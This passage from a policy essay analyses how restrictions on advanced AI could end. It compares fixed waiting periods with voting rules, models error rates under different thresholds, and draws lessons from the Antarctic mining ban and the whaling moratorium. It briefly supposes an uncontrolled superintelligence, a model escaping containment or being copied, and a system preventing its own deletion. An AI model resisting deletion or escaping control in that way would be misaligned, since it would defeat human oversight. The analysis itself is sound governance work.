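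But the same ignorance is a reason not to let a restriction expire. A fixed waiting period ends even if the company spent the time on other things, or if its safety researchers found a problem on day 59 and need another month to understand it. An agency that noticed could extend the wait, but it would then have to make the contested judgement that the fixed period was meant to avoid. On one reading, the 2023 call for a six-month pause had the same weakness. ControlAI's 20-year horizon is only a planning target.

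How serious this is depends on what the timer controls. A mistake may be correctable after a 60-day wait, because the government can still block the model and the next generation will face its own wait. If a ban on superintelligence expired on a fixed date, there might be no chance to correct the first mistake. Timers seem best suited to slowing a process that other rules also govern. A legislature could also make the period a minimum, so that the restriction continued until a regulator published a finding.

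Competition with China limits how long a waiting period the United States could impose alone. Amodei puts the American laboratories' lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Parekh. If China did not slow down, a delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei is more hopeful about what the United States can do at home, though he also supports coordination with China.

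### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Critics who make this charge usually argue that large companies can pay for evaluators and lawyers and withstand delays more easily than smaller rivals, so strict rules protect the companies already ahead.

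Amodei (2026) had already written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic advocated regulation even when this brought accusations of capture. That shows persistence, but the terms of the November plan are a better reply, because a company that wanted protection from regulators would normally ask for the opposite. The plan's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would be exempt. The waiting period would burden the leading company most, because the leader has the strongest model to leave idle. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would not let companies use compliance as a defense against lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses the passages on state laws and lawsuits in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

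Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, is harder to defend. It would have pre-empted some state laws and limited when the government could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. An Anthropic spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies". Hashim fears that companies will write rules too weak to restrain them, which is almost the reverse of the usual argument about regulatory capture.

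In September a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute had asked the Senate to guard against that danger. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), urged senators to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards and to require independent audits. An evaluator's independence may depend on who pays. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results, but an evaluator who hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. SAFE's government evaluators would not need the company's business, though some might hope to work there later.

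A fixed waiting period gives lobbyists fewer opportunities than a regulator who decides case by case, because Congress sets its length once and in public. Amodei's version loses some of that advantage by letting an agency extend the wait. Companies that wanted to move on would only have to persuade the agency to do nothing until the wait ran out, rather than convince it that their models were safe.

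## How voting rules affect when a ban is lifted

Unlike a waiting period, a ban with no expiry date ends only when somebody decides to end it. The deciding body may lift the ban while the technology is still dangerous, which risks the disaster the ban was meant to prevent. Or it may keep the ban after lifting it has become safe, which delays benefits such as new medicines and gives states a reason to leave. A voting rule that makes one of these mistakes rarer often makes the other more common.

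### A model with independent members

A simple model shows the size of the trade-off, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of how real governments would behave. Suppose that each member of a body judges whether lifting the ban would be safe, and is wrong 20 per cent of the time whether or not it would be. Suppose also that the members' mistakes are independent.

If two members act by consensus, as in MIRI's November draft, and each is independently right 80 per cent of the time, they have a 4 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of lifting the ban when it is unsafe to do so, because both must be mistaken. When lifting would be safe, both must recognise it, which has a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8). In the other 36 per cent of cases, they wrongly keep the ban.

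A council of 15 that decides by eight votes, like the one in MIRI's September draft at full attendance, wrongly lifts the ban only if at least eight members are mistaken. The chance that exactly *k* members are mistaken is C(15, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(15−*k*), where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 15 members. The chance is about 0.35 per cent for exactly eight members and about 0.4 per cent for eight or more. The council wrongly keeps the ban equally often, because that also takes at least eight mistaken members.

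| Votes needed to lift the ban | Wrongly lifts | Wrongly keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 of 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 8 of 15 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 of 15 | 0.01% | 6% |
| 12 of 15 | 0.0001% | 35% |
| 15 of 15 | Almost never | 96% |

In the council of 15, each stricter voting rule makes the council less likely to lift the ban too early but more likely to delay needlessly. The larger council can still do better than the two-member body on both counts. With a threshold of 12 votes, it delays needlessly about as often as the two-member body and almost never lifts the ban too early.

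Unanimity becomes very hard to reach in a large body, even if its members rarely make mistakes. Suppose 190 states must all agree to lift a ban, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly objecting when lifting is right. The chance that none objects is 0.99^190, or about 15 per cent, so the ban would stay in place in about 85 per cent of those cases.

How far we can trust a decision to lift the ban depends on how often lifting is proposed too soon, as well as on the error rates. If lifting would be safe for only 100 of 1,000 proposals, the two-member body approves 64 of those 100 and 4 per cent of the other 900, which is 36. So 36 of its 100 decisions to lift are mistakes. When lifting requires eight votes of 15, the share is about 4 per cent. A treaty can reduce this share without changing the voting rule by restricting who may propose an end to the ban, or by requiring evidence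 before a proposal goes to a vote.

### Repeated votes and defaults

A body that wrongly keeps a ban can vote again the next year. If voters made fresh, independent mistakes at each yearly vote, the two members would delay a safe lifting by about seven months on average, and the 190 states would delay it by nearly six years.

Repeated votes also give a body more chances to lift the ban wrongly. If the two members have a 4 per cent chance of doing so at each yearly vote, the chance that they do so at least once in ten votes is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34 per cent. For a 15-member body that needs eight votes, it is about 4 per cent. These figures are too high if members tend to repeat the same judgement, but supporters of lifting the ban have a reason to keep proposing it because they need to win only once. A treaty could require several years or substantial new evidence before another proposal.

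The effect of a veto depends on what happens if the vote fails. In the model, the ban continues unless both members agree to lift it. If the ban instead expired unless both agreed to renew it, the body would wrongly let it end in 36 per cent of cases instead of 4, and wrongly keep it in 4 per cent instead of 36. A veto makes the default outcome more likely, so a drafter who mainly fears premature lifting should combine a high voting threshold with a ban that continues when the vote fails.

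### One report behind every vote

The large council does so well because the model assumes that members' votes are independent. The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why real voters are rarely independent. Even people who never speak to each other may rely on the same evidence, methods and concepts, and a secret ballot does not change that.

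If every member follows the same technical report, and that report has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the body also has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, whether it has two members or 190 and whether it needs a majority or unanimity.

Each member might also independently misread the report in 20 per cent of cases. A rule requiring eight of 15 votes would then wrongly lift the ban in about 10.3 per cent of cases, roughly 24 times the figure for independent members. Almost all of these errors would come from mistakes in the report itself. Requiring 12 votes would reduce the rate of wrongful lifting to about 6.5 per cent, but only because enough members would sometimes misread a mistaken report and reach the right answer by luck. It would also wrongly keep the ban in about 42 per cent of cases.

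Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as a jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the shared evidence is not misleading. They also showed that even an unlimited number of jurors may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same problem can arise when states rely on one report to decide whether to lift an AI ban. If 100 of 1,000 proposals to lift the ban come at a safe time, a report that is wrong 10 per cent of the time will endorse 90 of the safe proposals and 90 of the unsafe ones. A favourable report then leaves an even chance that lifting the ban is dangerous, however many states vote on it.

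A second investigation would help more than extra voters. If two independent reports, each wrong 10 per cent of the time, both had to be favourable, the chance of lifting the ban too early would fall to 1 per cent, but the body would wrongly keep the ban in 19 per cent of the cases where it should be lifted. These figures assume that the two teams' errors are independent. If both teams used the same testing software, or studied only the models that one company chose to show them, they could easily make the same mistake.

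Discussion can also bring in more evidence, but the order in which people reveal it can matter. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) models a group in which each member holds a few pieces of evidence and the losing side discloses what it has. Suppose there are 11 pieces, six for keeping an AI ban and five for lifting it, and each member has seen three. In a large group, most members initially favour keeping the ban. The minority then discloses all five pieces for lifting it. Nobody has seen more than three pieces on the other side, so everyone switches, and no supporters of the ban remain to disclose the six pieces for keeping it. The group ends up in favour of lifting the ban, although the full evidence favours keeping it. Publishing all the evidence before the first vote would prevent this.

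### Members with something to gain

The analysis so far has assumed that members are trying to find the right answer, but a government may vote for whatever benefits it. A government with leading AI companies could gain from an early end to the ban, while one whose industry is behind could gain from delay.

In the two-member body, which must reach consensus, a member that always votes to lift the ban leaves the decision to the other, so the chance of wrongly lifting it rises from 4 to 20 per cent. A member that always votes to keep the ban makes lifting it impossible. The consensus rule therefore gives some protection against a member that wants the ban lifted quickly, but doesn't protect against one that benefits from delay.

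A majority rule limits any one member's influence, but a small bloc can still have a large effect. If three of 15 members always vote to lift the ban, only five of the other 12 need to be mistaken for it to be lifted wrongly, and the chance of that rises from 0.4 to about 7 per cent. Three members who always vote to keep the ban raise the chance of needless delay by the same amount.

One remedy is to require agreement from groups with different interests. On the council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, a proposal with two thirds of the votes can still fail if most members of any one interest group oppose it. An AI treaty could similarly require separate majorities among states with leading AI companies and states without them. That would make it harder for either group to end the ban for its own benefit, but it would also let either group delay lifting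 it.

### The Antarctic mining ban

Two existing bans show how written exit clauses work in practice. Article 7 of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, signed in 1991 and usually called the Madrid Protocol, prohibits all activity relating to mineral resources in Antarctica except scientific research. Article 25 sets out how the parties can change that prohibition.

Until 2048, a change needs the unanimous agreement of the Consultative Parties, the states with a vote in Antarctic decisions, as the notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013) explain. The protocol came into force in 1998, and once 50 years have passed a second route opens:

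1. Any Consultative Party may request a review conference.
2. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all the parties, which must include three quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991, or 20 of them.
3. The amendment takes effect once three quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all of the original 26.

An amendment becomes easier to adopt in 2048, but each of the original 26 states can still stop it from taking effect. If each state independently had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly blocking an amendment, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23 per cent.

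Even with enough votes, the prohibition continues unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force, with an agreed way to decide whether an activity is acceptable and on what conditions. An amendment to Article 7 proposed at the conference must include that regime. Such a regime has proved hard to establish. Governments spent six years negotiating a convention on Antarctic minerals, concluded in 1988, but it could take effect only if every state with a territorial claim joined, and by 1989 it was clear that some would not.

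Parties can also get around the veto by leaving the protocol. If the conference adopts an amendment and it has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice that it is leaving, and its departure takes effect two years later. A single state could therefore keep the ban in the text by refusing to ratify the amendment, but other countries could still free themselves from the ban by leaving. If a conference adopted an amendment in 2048, the first departures by this route could take effect in 2053.

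The Antarctic environmental protocol is often mistakenly thought to expire in 2048. According to Tracey's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, the parties adopted a resolution in 2016 noting that it does not expire then. Some readers have made the same mistake about the 20 years in ControlAI's plan. A treaty with a review date should state plainly that the ban continues if the review changes nothing.

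The Antarctic mining ban's rule about a replacement regime is the part most worth copying. An AI treaty could provide that no amendment permitting superintelligence takes effect until a binding licensing system is in force. This would prevent governments from ending the ban before they agree on safeguards. It is unclear whether such a clause would hold under pressure, because nobody has yet been able to use the post-2048 procedure, and mining under the Antarctic ice would be so expensive that few companies have had a strong reason to fight the ban.

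### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) adopted its moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982 by 25 votes to seven, with five abstentions. Changing the IWC's rules requires a three-quarters majority, not counting abstentions (IWC, *Press Release*, 2011), so the moratorium received one more vote than the 24 it needed.

Paragraph 10(e) of the IWC's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2019) sets catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season at sea and the 1986 season on the coast, "and thereafter". The commission had to keep the provision under review on "the best scientific advice" and, by 1990 at the latest, assess the effects on whale stocks and "consider modification" of the ban. It did not have to change the limits, which would stay at zero until three quarters voted for something else.

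The scientists completed much of their assigned work, though later than the text suggested. According to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, its Scientific Committee reviewed the state of whale stocks and spent over eight years on a new method of calculating safe catch limits. The commission accepted the method's specification in 1992, but by then it also wanted a system of inspection and observation before lifting the ban, to make sure that whalers kept to the limits.

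Governments began negotiating that system in 1994 but disagreed about how many international observers there should be, how to track ships, whether to check whale meat in markets against DNA records, and who would pay. In 2004 the commission's chair proposed a complete package. Under it, paragraph 10(e) would stop applying on a set date, and for an initial period of perhaps five years whalers could hunt only in waters under national jurisdiction. Catches above zero would be possible only for stocks on which the scientists had given advice, and there were very few of those at the time.

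This careful exit procedure failed largely because governments disagreed about its purpose. Some objected to any link between the control system and the end of the moratorium. Others found the safeguards inadequate. In 2005 Japan proposed a version that would have lifted the ban. It lost by 23 votes to 29, and would have needed 39 of the 52 votes cast to pass. In 2006 the negotiators reported an impasse, and the commission planned no further formal work. That same year, members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but a bare majority could not change the catch limits.

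Supporters of whaling can fairly say that the commission asked for a scientific method, received one and then added a further condition. But the new condition was also reasonable, because a safe catch limit is of little use if nobody can check the catch. The IWC acknowledges that the 1982 decision reflected both scientific uncertainty and disagreement about whether whaling was acceptable. Better population estimates could reduce the uncertainty, but they could not change the position of a government that objected to killing whales at all. Members of an AI body might similarly accept the evidence that a system was controllable and still oppose it because of unemployment or the concentration of power.

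The three-quarters rule has also blocked opponents of whaling. A proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic won 40 votes to 14 in 2024 but fell short, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling*. It needed 41 votes to pass. Both sides failed again at the next meeting, in Hobart in 2026. Kessler's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that the sanctuary did not pass and that Grenada withdrew a draft resolution by Antigua and Barbuda that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, which left the moratorium intact. If all 89 current members of the commission voted, 23 could preserve the ban, and the same number could have prevented its adoption.

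Some countries have avoided the whaling ban without a vote to lift it. Norway and Russia objected to paragraph 10(e) in time and have not withdrawn their objections, so it doesn't bind them. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that let it resume commercial whaling from 2006 if talks on the control system were not making progress. Eighteen governments objected to this reservation. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. The Madrid Protocol allows no reservations, so a country cannot use one to exempt itself from the protocol's mining ban.

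An AI treaty that committed its members only to "consider" lifting the ban after a scientific review could end up in the same position. For the review to matter, the treaty would need to state which findings are required, what other conditions must be met, and whether members must then vote within a fixed time. It could still require a large majority, but a member that voted no would have to explain which condition had not been met.

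### Where the comparison with AI fails

Bans on whaling and Antarctic mining differ from an AI ban most in what happens after a mistake. If the IWC set a catch limit too high, surveys could show the stock declining, and the commission could lower the limit before the species disappeared. A mine in Antarctica could do damage that lasted for centuries, but most of it would be local, and governments could close the mine. An uncontrolled superintelligence might leave nobody able to restore the ban.

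As a rough model, suppose that lifting a ban too early does *L* times as much harm as a year of needless delay. Lifting it now is then better than waiting a year only if the chance that lifting is unsafe is below 1/(1 + *L*). That threshold is about 9 per cent if a mistake is as harmful as ten years of delay, as it might be for a whale stock that needs a decade to recover, and 0.1 per cent if it is as harmful as 1,000 years of delay.

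In the earlier example, where one proposal in ten was safe, a decision by eight of 15 independent members left about a 4 per cent chance that lifting was unsafe. That risk would be acceptable for whaling but about 40 times too high for the AI system. Delay may also do far more harm for AI than for whaling, since a safe superintelligence could save many lives, and greater harm from delay would make *L* smaller. But if wrongly lifting the ban could lead to human extinction, *L* would still be very large on most views of what the future is worth.

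The two older bans can also survive some cheating or refusal. Norway's hunt does not destroy the whale populations that other countries protect. But one country outside an AI ban might be enough to build the system that the others had agreed not to build. The whaling moratorium's long survival is therefore weak evidence that an AI treaty could survive similar objections.

A long deadlock is less risky for a whaling ban than for an AI ban. Members of the International Whaling Commission have argued for decades while the moratorium stayed in force, and inspectors can recognise a whaling ship as easily as they could in 1986. An AI ban could become unenforceable during such a long deadlock as algorithms improved, unless the treaty let its members tighten the limits quickly.

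Drafters can make some of the early steps easier to reverse. The 2004 whaling package would at first have restricted where whalers could hunt, and an AI treaty could similarly raise its compute threshold gradually and keep each new model inside a guarded site. If tests revealed a problem, the operators could delete the model and the members could restore the old threshold, provided the model had not escaped and nobody had copied it. Mistakes would then do less harm, which would justify a less demanding vote for these steps. A step to superintelligence could not rely on this safeguard, because the system might be able to prevent its own deletion.
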